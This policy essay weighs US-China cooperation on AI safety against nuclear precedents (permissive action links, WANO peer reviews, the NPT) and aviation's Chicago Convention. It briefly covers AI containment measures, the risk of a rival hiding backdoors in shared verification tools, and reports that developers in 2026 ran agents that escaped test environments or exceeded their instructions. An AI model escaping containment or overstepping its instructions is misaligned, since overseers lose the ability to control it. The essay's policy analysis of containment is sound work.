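Later administrations were less willing to share PALs. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that the Clinton administration withheld them from China in the early 1990s because it feared teaching China too much about American weapons. Officials debated sharing them with Pakistan at least twice, after its nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts favoured sharing them because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable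 to terrorists, but State Department officials ruled that a transfer would break American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Bush administration set up a programme to help Pakistan secure its weapons, but left out PALs.

The Pakistanis also had doubts, suspecting that American parts might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off Pakistan's weapons. A Chinese laboratory that received American software for containing AI agents could reasonably have a similar worry. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could hide a backdoor in jointly developed verification tools. They propose developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which should also work for containment software.

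### Why some know-how is hard to hand over

In his 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether a state can share it with a rival. An American official could describe an early permissive action link (PAL), a lock on a nuclear weapon, in a short paper that a colleague could check for secrets before release. Engineers built later locks much more deeply into the warhead, so teaching someone to make one meant discussing how the warhead worked.

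Complex safety work also depends on tacit knowledge, skill that engineers acquire through practice and can't fully write down. They pass it on by working alongside other engineers, looking at their equipment and answering questions as they come up. Officials can't approve those answers in advance, so the government has to trust the scientists involved, and the scientists have to trust one another. American and Russian weapons scientists built some of that trust in the 1990s, and in Ding's account it helped the two countries share more complicated methods.

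Hostility alone does not explain these cases well. The United States helped the Soviet Union at one of the most dangerous points of the Cold War, but refused to give Pakistan PALs when it needed Pakistan's cooperation against terrorists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may explain the refusal to Pakistan, which is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, but not the refusal to China, which is. Still, Ding has only a few cases, and relations with Russia were unusually good in the 1990s. Good relations may have led to both the scientific contacts and the sharing, in which case the contacts mattered less than he thinks.

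China and the United States also began to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s, Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as the leader in all these fields. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. An American engineer who wanted to teach a Chinese counterpart a difficult AI safety method would have to start with roughly this level of contact.

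### Reactor operators visit one another

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 convinced nuclear operators that a disaster at one plant would hurt them all, and in May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). An international team carried out its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary, according to WANO's *Our history*. All commercial nuclear operators now belong, and together they run about 430 reactors, a count given by a later WANO chief executive in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes*. Reviewers visit each reactor every four years. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* reports that WANO now also collects about 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing.

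These visits qualify Ding's argument, because governments that distrust each other still let reviewers from one country walk around a plant in another and teach in person. Teaching in person seems to be a serious obstacle mainly when the experts' other knowledge is secret. A reviewer who knows why a valve sticks or how to train a night shift knows little that would help a bomb designer, and a power station in Hungary does not compete for customers with one in South Carolina. AI developers are often less able to separate what they share from what they protect, because they compete for the same customers and the engineers who know how to contain a model often know how to build one.

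The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) keeps the findings of its plant reviews secret. Peter Prozesky, then its chief executive, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* that reviewers could be "far more aggressive and forthright" if the plant knew nobody would publish the result. WANO's governors debated publication at length after the 2011 Fukushima accident and decided against it. They did introduce a rating from 1 to 5, and chief executives discuss one another's performance at closed meetings, which puts pressure on the weaker ones. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell how well this works, and Fukushima's operator was itself a WANO member.

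Governments have a more public process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996. Every three years, each country reports on its plants and the others review the report, according to Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR, 2026). The Convention's *Summary Report* (2026) records that 87 of the 98 parties attended the latest meeting in April, including the United States, China and Russia. Before the meeting, the parties sent one another 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. But 13 parties submitted no report, China submitted its report late, and 33 parties asked no questions.

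Rivalry did affect the review meeting when Russia tried to report on the Zaporizhzhia plant, which it has seized from Ukraine. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) called reporting by a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant "not credible" and a threat to the integrity of the review. The other reviews still went ahead, and countries at odds over the war could question one another about reactor safety, at least at plants whose ownership nobody disputed.

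American and Chinese AI developers could copy WANO's arrangement without waiting for a treaty. Engineers from each country would review how the other country's developers contain their agents and respond to accidents, and would keep the findings confidential. The developers would need to agree beforehand on what the reviewers could access, because a reviewer who saw the training code would learn about capabilities as well as safety.

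### What AI safety work could leak

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any joint safety research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets (such as weak points in a power grid), or give a partner the chance to do harm (for example, by planting a backdoor). They consider shared protocols and verification methods easier for rivals to work on together than shared infrastructure or evaluations.

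The table applies those four risks to the work that engineers might exchange, roughly from the least risky to the most.

| Work | What a rival could gain | Risk | What rivals could share most safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident formats | Almost nothing | Low | Definitions and blank report forms |
| Security of weights | General standards reveal little; one developer's defences would help a thief | Low for standards, high for details | Requirements, without the designs that meet them |
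| Test protocols | Ways to get more out of a model, and a target to aim at | Low for test software, high for weapons and cyber tests | Software and tests on harmless subjects |
| Safeguards | Ways around another country's protections | Medium | Containment methods that do not depend on secrecy |
| Test results | How strong a model is and where it fails | Medium to high | Whether a model passed, without the transcripts |
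| Alignment training | A model that follows instructions better | High | Published research |

A common form for reporting incidents would help the United States and China understand each other's warnings. The form itself is harmless, but a completed report could reveal an unrepaired flaw that had let an agent escape. The sender could leave out the technical details until engineers had fixed the flaw, but a recipient whose networks had the same flaw would then have less information to protect them.

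Sharing a general rule for weight security also reveals much less than sharing how it is applied. Bucknall and colleagues point out that countries worked together on international cryptography standards while keeping their own systems secret. A similar standard for AI could require developers to store weights in tamper-resistant hardware without revealing how any particular company does so. Helping China protect its unreleased models would also make them harder for American intelligence services to steal. Washington might accept that if it was more afraid of criminals getting the weights.

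Test protocols vary more in how much capability they reveal. The software that runs a test reveals little, and the British government already publishes its own, called Inspect. But testers also use elicitation techniques, which are methods of drawing out a model's best performance. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Sharing a similar technique today might improve a rival's model. A developer who wants a model to have cyberattack skills can also use a hard test of those skills to measure progress.

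Sharing test results raises a different problem, because each side can learn from them how far ahead or behind it is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that this knowledge can reduce or increase the danger. States may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but they may cut corners on safety to win if they discover they are close. Sharing only whether a system passed a containment test would reveal less about each side's position than sharing its full scores.

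Alignment training is the hardest item for supporters of sharing standards alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at doing what users ask, which is much of what customers pay for. MacCarthy and Schonander include alignment in their exchange, but a Chinese developer would also want it for commercial reasons. At least one item on their list therefore fails their own test of leaving capability unchanged, unless the two sides share only published methods.

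A lot of safety research has already been published. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner. The dispute over leaks is therefore about the work that companies and governments have kept private, which is smaller than safety research as a whole but probably more valuable.

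These rankings are informed judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much any method would help a rival, and they leave the benefits of cooperation to later work. Those benefits matter because the safest things to share are often the least useful. For example, a shared form for reporting incidents will not keep an agent inside its test environment.

Containment is the most promising exception. Some of the basic steps can be described on one page: cutting the agent off from the internet, giving it passwords that work nowhere else, recording what it does, and letting a separate system stop it. These steps don't make a model more capable, and a laboratory in Shanghai could follow them without in-person help from American engineers. That makes them more like an early PAL than a modern one. But containing the strongest agents probably takes skills that nobody has written down.

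### When a safer method leads to more accidents

Sharing a safety method could be harmful even if it transferred no capability, because a laboratory that trusts its containment may run stronger agents and run them more often. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when each risky act becomes safer.

A laboratory that makes ten risky runs a year, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident, has an 18 percent chance of at least one accident that year (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If a rival gives it a method that halves the risk of each run, and it responds by making thirty runs a year, the chance rises to 26 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰). To avoid increasing its overall risk, the laboratory would have to limit itself to about twenty runs. If the method instead cut the risk to 0.2 percent per run, thirty runs would carry only a 6 percent chance of an accident.

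Stafford and colleagues show how competition can produce this response. In their model, two states race to win a decisive advantage with a new technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two states.

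In one of the paper's cases, *e* is 0.3, one state is a step ahead, and using the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. If the powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent, both states can do best by not using it until one of them has fully mastered the technology. Below about 17 percent, both use it at every stage. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would lead both states to use a technology they had been avoiding, and would raise the overall chance of disaster. Once both are using the powerful version, any further improvement makes the race safer.

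Greater enmity can make a state so desperate not to lose that it will use the powerful version of an AI system even when that version is very dangerous. Making that version safer is then less likely to tempt the state into a risk it wouldn't already take. On this reasoning, sharing a half-finished safety method with a cautious rival is riskier for the United States than sharing it with a reckless one.

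In the same model, a leak could reduce the shared danger by helping a capable laggard catch up. A laggard that is desperate to win may gamble on a technology it barely understands, and it can become more careful once it is closer to the leader. But a leak might also bring a laggard into the race that had been too far behind to compete. An American official would have to know which of these descriptions fits China, and might well get it wrong.

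Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they can offer one that cuts the risk substantially. They also suggest making a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it instead. Both suggestions come from a model that makes the strong assumptions that the race has a single winner and that a disaster is worse than losing. The results also describe the safest behaviour that the states could settle on, which real governments may not manage.

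How much risk compensation matters probably depends on what people are already doing. In July 2026, developers in both countries were running agents that got out of their test environments or exceeded their instructions. Better containment would make many runs safer that they were going to make anyway. Autonomous weapons are more worrying. Stafford and colleagues note that major powers have held back from fully autonomous ones partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A method that halved the mistakes might end that restraint, and a general who received it from a rival would have no obligation to keep a human involved.

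### Measuring what a rival would gain

The United States could partly determine, without China's help, how much capability it would leak by sharing a safety method. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, so an American laboratory can download one, apply the method, and measure the model's skill at programming, mathematics and cyberattack before and after. If the method made the model less likely to break out of its test environment without changing those scores, sharing it would probably leak little. If it also made the model better at programming, officials should treat it as a capability gain, even if its inventors call it a safety method. A Chinese developer might gain more by combining the method with unpublished work, so the test would show only the minimum leak.

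Officials could run a second experiment to test whether a written description of a safety method is enough to share it. They could give the description to an AI security institute in an allied country, forbid its staff to speak to the inventors, and see whether the staff could make the method work. If the staff succeeded, officials could check the document for secrets and send it to China. If the staff needed a month of visits with the inventors, sharing the method would require the kind of scientific relationship that Americans had with Russians in the 1990s, which the United States does not have with China now.

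Risk compensation is harder to test because it depends on what laboratories do after they receive a method. Testing it requires counting their risky runs before and after, and developers have little reason to reveal those numbers to a competitor. Each side could make reporting a condition of the exchange, perhaps disclosing only whether its runs had more than doubled. If a method halves the risk of each run, doubling the number of runs cancels the benefit. Without that information, it is safer to start with methods that cut the risk of each run by much more than half.

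## Does access buy restraint? The nuclear record

A country that accepted safety commitments in exchange for a restricted AI model would be making a trade similar to one governments have already made with nuclear technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognises their right to reactors and other peaceful nuclear technology. Very few of these countries have built a bomb. Political scientists disagree about how much access to the technology contributed to that, and some think supplying it made weapons programmes more likely.

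### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first American plan would have kept dangerous nuclear technology out of national control. In March 1946, a US government committee concluded in the Acheson-Lilienthal report that nuclear power and nuclear weapons required the same industry. Inspectors could visit a uranium plant without learning how its owner would use it the next year. The committee therefore wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safer work to governments. Enforcement would rely more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946 (Williams, 2005), adding penalties that no great power could veto.

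The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only after an international authority was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post, describes the American offer as a "pinky promise" in return for intrusive inspections. The two sides haggled until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Under the American plan, Moscow would have had to admit inspectors early and wait for its reward from a rival that might change its mind. It also had the option of building a bomb itself. China would be in much the same position if Washington offered it American models after several years of good behaviour.

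Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the plan for lessons about other technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government may endorse a plan because it expects its rival to refuse. In passages included in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they add that the world had already seen nuclear weapons destroy cities. AI negotiators may have no comparable demonstration, so they should expect even weaker support.

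In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious plan, later known as Atoms for Peace. Countries would get help with civil nuclear technology and would let inspectors check how they used it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done both jobs since 1957. *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’* (Brown, 2012) describes its safeguards as measures to verify that countries account for their nuclear material and do not divert it to weapons. But in the early years, a country could accept inspection of a reactor it had imported and build another that nobody inspected.

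The NPT closed much of this gap. Ireland had led calls for such a treaty since the 1950s, but according to Gibbons (2021), the United States and the Soviet Union began drafting it only in the mid-1960s, after they realized how much the spread of nuclear weapons threatened them. Three of its articles set out the trade.

- Article II: countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, or to seek help in making them.
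- Article III: these countries accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. Suppliers promise not to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to any country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material.
- Article IV: every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as it honours its promise about weapons. Members also undertake to help one another get the technology.

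Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. That promise would be worth little without the inspections under Article III, which also give suppliers some confidence that the technology they share under Article IV will stay in civil use. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament, but many other members think they have neglected this promise.

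Article IV does not specify how much technology a country gets, or oblige any particular supplier to sell it a reactor. It may not have started as an exchange. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, cites another historian's finding that the negotiators had no shared understanding that they were trading nuclear assistance for restraint. Suppliers began to enforce such an exchange several years later.

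### How India's test changed the terms

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", so it could also claim to have kept its word to Canada.

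Until then, the United States had done little to make other countries join. In 1969, Richard Nixon ordered officials not to pressure anyone. He and Henry Kissinger even secretly told Japan that they did not want it to ratify, hoping to keep China unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions. After India's test, American officials decided to push countries that were close to a decision, starting with Italy and Japan.

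The test had made Italy less willing to ratify the NPT, and some Italian officials wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. American diplomats hinted that nuclear fuel and export credits would be easier to get if Italy joined the treaty. Canada was blunter when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, promising only that it would consider supplying uranium once Italy had ratified. Italy sought a waiver that would let it satisfy its suppliers without joining, but its partners refused, and it ratified in May. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told one of his own ambassadors that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification of the NPT". This is strong evidence that access mattered, since Moro had less reason to flatter the suppliers in a message to his own diplomat.

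Japan was harder to persuade because the United States was planning to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty. Japanese opponents pointed out that a country evidently didn't need to join to get American fuel. Their argument weakened when Washington demanded safeguards on every nuclear facility in both countries and the sales stalled. Japan ratified in June 1976. The United States would face the same problem if it offered Mythos to countries that adopted a testing standard and then gave it to a favoured ally that had not.

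Suppliers also had to stop undercutting one another. In November 1975 they met in London as the group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members ask buyers to accept IAEA safeguards. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, and the group did the same in 1992.

Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, argues from case studies that conditions of this kind were an effective way to bring countries into the NPT, and that membership made any later weapons programme harder to pursue. But countries did not always show restraint as soon as they joined. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 after Canada threatened to withhold reactors, but kept its weapons programme until later in the decade. One successful trade also did not guarantee another. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon’s Tool Kit*, a review of a book by Gibbons,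 the United States helped bring Egypt into the NPT but failed to get it to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

### Do civil programmes lead to bombs?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Assistance makes a bomb cheaper, so a country that already has the engineers may start a weapons programme in response to a threat that would not have justified starting from nothing. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion in 2014 about countries that received technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle from the IAEA itself.

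Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked instead at countries that were building or running nuclear power stations. His data have 6,198 entries, one for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. A country with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25 percent for a country without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, countries with a reactor had the higher chance, at 0.51 percent compared with 0.20 percent for those without.

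These percentages correspond to only 15 programme starts in 47 years. Just one was in a country with a working reactor, and four were in countries with a reactor working or under construction. With so few cases, classifying one country differently can change the result. Iran, for instance, had suspended work on its power reactor when it began its weapons programme, and without Iran the second difference is no longer close to statistical significance.

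Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller used logistic regression, which estimates how one factor changes the odds of an event while holding others constant. In seven of his nine versions, nuclear energy programmes were associated with lower odds of seeking weapons, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. In the version that adjusts for wealth and industry and uses the broadest measure of an energy programme, having a programme is associated with 40 percent higher odds, and having a substantial industrial base with odds about seven times as high.

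A 40 percent increase is small when the starting risk is this low. If a country has a 0.2 percent chance of starting a weapons programme each year, a 40 percent increase raises its chance over 30 years from about 6 percent to about 8 percent. Miller's data can't rule out an effect of that size, and he more or less concedes this when he discusses their limited statistical power. The data are better evidence against the old fear that power stations regularly lead to bombs.

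Among countries that sought nuclear weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded (about 44 percent), compared with three of the eight without (about 38 percent). These figures count North Korea as having no energy programme, although an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there before the country's first nuclear test. If North Korea is counted as having one, the success rates become 50 percent with a programme and about 29 percent without.

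### Why the studies disagree

The researchers measured different kinds of access and different outcomes.

| Study | Access | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuhrmann | Civil nuclear cooperation agreements | Seeking or acquiring weapons | More likely |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA aid on the fuel cycle | Seeking or acquiring weapons | More likely |
| Miller | Power reactors | Seeking or acquiring weapons | No clear effect |
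| Gibbons | Assistance offered on conditions | Joining non-proliferation agreements | More likely |

Miller left out research reactors because the current policy debate is about power stations, and because countries such as Norway and Jamaica have had research reactors without going on to nuclear power. But India made its plutonium in a research reactor. Iran also secretly experimented between 1988 and 1992 with fuel pellets it had irradiated in the Tehran research reactor, according to a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations. Miller's null result therefore provides little evidence about one of the best-known routes to a bomb.

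Fuhrmann's measure has the opposite weakness. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. An agreement may show only that a government was interested in nuclear technology, not that it received much help.

Both studies are also open to selection effects, since the countries that get access may already differ from those that do not. In a separate study of more than 2,000 agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favour other democracies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier may well be in a dangerous region, and so want a bomb whether or not it gets a reactor, while an ally under American protection may be less inclined to want one.

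Suppose that assistance has no effect on whether a country seeks a bomb. Of 100 countries, 20 face a serious threat and have a 30 percent chance of seeking one, while the other 80 have a 5 percent chance. If suppliers help 10 countries from each group, about 18 percent of the countries they help will seek a bomb, compared with 8 percent of the rest, and assistance will appear to encourage weapons programs. If they instead help 20 countries that face no serious threat, the figures are 5 percent and 11 percent, and assistance will appear to prevent them. A researcher can adjust for threats that appear in the data, such as past military disputes, but not for fears that a government kept private.

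Causation can also run in reverse, since a government that already wants a bomb may ask for civil technology as cover. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors after they had started weapons programmes. Miller tried to reduce this problem by comparing each year's reactors with the following year's decisions, but this helps only if the government had not decided earlier.

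Finally, the terms of supply changed during the period. India got its reactor when suppliers asked for little, while Italy had to join the treaty to be sure of its uranium. An average over the whole period could hide a harmful effect before 1974 and a useful one afterwards.

Fuhrmann and Miller could therefore both be right. A supplier can't take back what it teaches a scientist about plutonium, whereas a power station needs foreign fuel for decades. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology were an important cause of proliferation. This technology includes plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, which allow a country to make its own bomb material. On this evidence, the kind of help matters more than the total amount.

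### When dependence worked

Sweden designed its nuclear energy programme so that it could also produce plutonium for weapons. But its reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963, Swedish officials had found that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. These reactors produced plutonium less suited to bombs and came with American inspections. The United States had deliberately kept the fuel cheap to encourage this choice. Sweden had other reasons not to build a bomb, but trying to get one through its power programme made it more dependent on the United States, which opposed a Swedish bomb.

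Taiwan's dependence was more immediate. At a 1977 meeting about American demands over the nuclear programme, most officials said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The fuel was only part of the pressure, since the United States was also threatening Taiwan's security guarantees and foreign aid.

Energy programmes also attract attention. Miller used 60 declassified US intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. American agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of the assessments of countries with energy programmes and in 52 percent of the others. They overestimated it in 48 percent of the assessments of countries with energy programmes and in 15 percent of the others, so about a third of the assessments were correct in each group. Suspicion probably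 helps deter cheating, but it can also get a country penalised for progress it has not made. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which a country with an energy programme was seeking weapons, compared with 9 percent for countries without one.

Dependence on a supplier did not produce restraint when the supplier was unwilling to use it as leverage or could not credibly promise to end the pressure. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and then waived them because it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders thought giving up the bomb would not end the sanctions against them, since foreign governments also objected to apartheid.

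The trade also has little effect on a country that doesn't want what the supplier offers. Israel, North Korea and Iraq pursued weapons mostly through secret facilities and without a civil power programme to lose. A supplier's influence shrinks when buyers can go elsewhere. Miller's policy brief for the Belfer Center (2017) attributes this risk to the decline of the American nuclear industry. Russia now leads the nuclear market, according to oiip's *Atoms for Asean*.

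### Reactors, electricity and AI models

Giving a government a model's weights is somewhat like supplying it with a reactor. The government holds the technology on its own territory, can study it, and can use it in ways the supplier did not intend. Ordinary or vetted use of a hosted model is more like buying electricity from a reactor in another country. The buyer gets much of the benefit, but the supplier keeps the machinery and can switch it off.

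| AI access | Nearest nuclear equivalent | What the supplier can take back | What the recipient keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary or vetted use over the internet | Electricity from a foreign reactor | All further use, on the same day | Answers it already has, including any software flaws |
| Possession of the weights | A reactor with a lifetime's fuel | Updates and support | A model it can run, change and copy |
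| Computing power, data and staff to train models | An enrichment plant and the engineers to run it | Replacement chips and parts | The ability to make new models |

Even the reactor comparison is too favourable to sharing weights. Reactors need new fuel, usually every year or two, so a foreign supplier has regular chances to withhold it. Weights don't run out, so a supplier that wants to punish a breach can withhold only the next model.

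A still bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, and making them takes large, specialised plants. IAEA inspectors can weigh the material and compare the amount with a country's records. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as a rough measure of what a country might need for one bomb. Stealing that much leaves a store 8 kilograms short, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. Inspectors therefore can't find an undeclared copy by counting the declared ones.

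Hosted access gives an AI supplier better control than any uranium exporter has had. Anthropic can record each request, limit the number of users and close an account within minutes. Taiwan could have run its reactors for a while on the fuel it already had, but a bank whose access to Mythos ends has no reserve. The threat of withdrawal is therefore unusually strong, although its strength depends on how much the recipient relies on the model. In 1977, Taiwan was planning to get half its electricity from nuclear plants, whereas a bank that began using Mythos last month could stop without much trouble. The supplier's power would grow as hospitals and ministries came to depend on its models, which is what worried America's allies after June.

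A country that receives electricity can't extract plutonium from it, but a country with hosted access to a model can ask for a way to break into a neighbour's bank. Permitted use can cause harm even if nobody steals the model. An AI version of safeguards would therefore have to check what users do with the answers, which is harder than checking that fuel rods are still in place. Logs would help, though a defender and an attacker may send the same request.

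The two trades also impose different obligations. Under the NPT, a country gives up nuclear weapons but keeps nuclear power, and the physical boundary between them is fairly clear. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, while weapons usually use uranium enriched to around 90 percent. No comparable measurement separates an AI model that defends networks from one that attacks them. An AI agreement would probably have to require continuing work, such as testing each new model and guarding its weights, and a country can do this work badly for years without openly breaking its promise.

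Italy and Japan also had bargaining power in 1974 because each could have built a bomb, much as the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model has bargaining power because it can resume the race. The nuclear record is therefore most relevant to the few countries that could build a frontier model soon, and to those whose data centres or weak security could endanger others.

The NPT does not specify whether the right to peaceful nuclear technology includes enrichment and reprocessing. According to the Carnegie Endowment, George W. Bush asked suppliers in 2004 to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it, but the suppliers could not agree. Indonesia and Vietnam still interpret Article IV of the treaty as giving them a legal right to this technology, according to oiip. Any AI agreement that promised "access" without specifying the level could cause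 the same kind of dispute, because one government might expect a user account and another the model's weights.

### What would settle the question

More statistics on the same 15 weapons programmes are unlikely to settle the nuclear dispute. It would be better to compare countries that received reactors with similar countries that were about to receive one when the deal collapsed for reasons unrelated to their weapons ambitions, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a change of government in the supplying country. If the countries that lost their deals later sought weapons less often, Fuhrmann's concern would look stronger. There may be too few such cases for a firm answer, so historians would also need cabinet records like those from Taiwan, which show whether leaders who were considering a bomb worried about losing their fuel.

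Governments could set up a much clearer test for AI. The United States could offer vetted use of a restricted model to several countries that had already refused the same burdensome safety rule, such as requiring their developers to have every model independently tested before release. It would publish the terms and make the offer to some of these countries a year before the others, choosing the order by lot to avoid favouring its friends. If the countries with an early offer adopted the rule sooner, access would have secured a commitment. To find out whether it had also produced restraint, outside testers would have to check whether developers in those countries held back models that failed, and whether they still did so once they could get an equally good model from someone else.

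## Can standards be agreed while access is settled separately? The aviation record

Nuclear suppliers came to make access depend on commitments, whereas civil aviation initially kept the two separate. In 1944 governments tried to settle both the rules for safe flying and the right to carry passengers between countries. They agreed on the rules and left most of the rights to separate deals. Aviation is therefore the best precedent for AI talks that leave model access off the agenda. It is also a warning, because many countries did not meet the standards until the United States and the EU began to restrict those countries' airlines.

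### From Chicago to Bermuda

Delegates from 54 countries met in Chicago in November 1944 to plan for air travel after the war. The official history from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that grew out of the conference, describes four rival plans. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and run the main long-distance routes, but a committee quickly rejected their plan. Britain wanted an authority with wide discretion to allocate routes, fix fares and decide how many flights each airline could run. Canada wanted an authority with similar powers but bound by set formulas. The United States wanted an authority that would only handle technical matters and give advice.

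The American, British and Canadian delegations spent eight days in closed talks without agreeing on the "fifth freedom", an airline's right to pick up and set down passengers at stops along a route. For example, an American airline flying from New York to Rome through London would want to sell seats from London to Rome, but British and Italian airlines would want those passengers too. The Americans and the British both accepted that this right needed a limit, but no formula suited everyone.

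The conference put the disputed rights into separate, optional agreements. By June 1947, 36 countries had accepted the one that let airlines fly over a country or land there to refuel. The agreement that covered all five freedoms never had more than 17 members, and the United States itself left in 1947. The main treaty, the Chicago Convention, came into force without the disputed economic articles. The delegates also produced 188 pages of draft technical rules on matters such as airworthiness and air traffic control. Ten subcommittees wrote them in a few weeks, according to *Back to the Future* by IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers.

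Pairs of countries then traded routes. The United States signed an agreement with Portugal in December 1945, using a standard form the Chicago conference had recommended. Its agreement with Britain, reached in Bermuda in February 1946, mattered more because these two governments had caused the deadlock. According to the Spectator's *The Bermuda Agreement* (1946), the British at Chicago had thought regulation of air traffic "merest common sense", while the Americans were determined to avoid it. In Bermuda, Britain gave up fixed limits on the number of flights, and the United States accepted that both governments would have a say over fares. Many countries later copied the arrangement.

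### Why the technical rules were easier

When British pilots and American controllers use the same radio phrases, flying is safer for both countries and neither loses anything. But countries competed over routes, because a passenger who flew from London to Rome on an American airline was a passenger lost to British airlines. The United States had the strongest airlines and the best long-range aircraft, so it gained most from open competition. Countries with weaker airlines wanted protection from it.

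The Convention also covers only civil aviation, which excludes the military aircraft that governments cared about most. Delegations could therefore agree on standards such as runway lighting without discussing the design of their bombers.

The failure to agree on routes did little damage because each government controlled its own airspace, and any two could open a route without waiting for the rest. An airline that got landing rights this way still needed the common technical rules to use them. This part of the precedent is encouraging for AI. The United States could negotiate access to Mythos with Japan or Estonia one at a time while a wider group worked on containment, as long as neither set of talks had to wait for the other to finish.

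### How the standards work

ICAO has no legislature, and its members have never agreed to obey whatever it decides. A new standard goes through these steps.

1. Experts draft it, ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviews it, and governments comment on the draft.
2. The ICAO Council, which has 36 elected member states, adopts it by a two-thirds vote.
3. Governments usually have about three months to object. The standard takes effect unless a majority of them register disapproval.
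4. Each country writes the standard into its own rules or tells ICAO how its practice differs.

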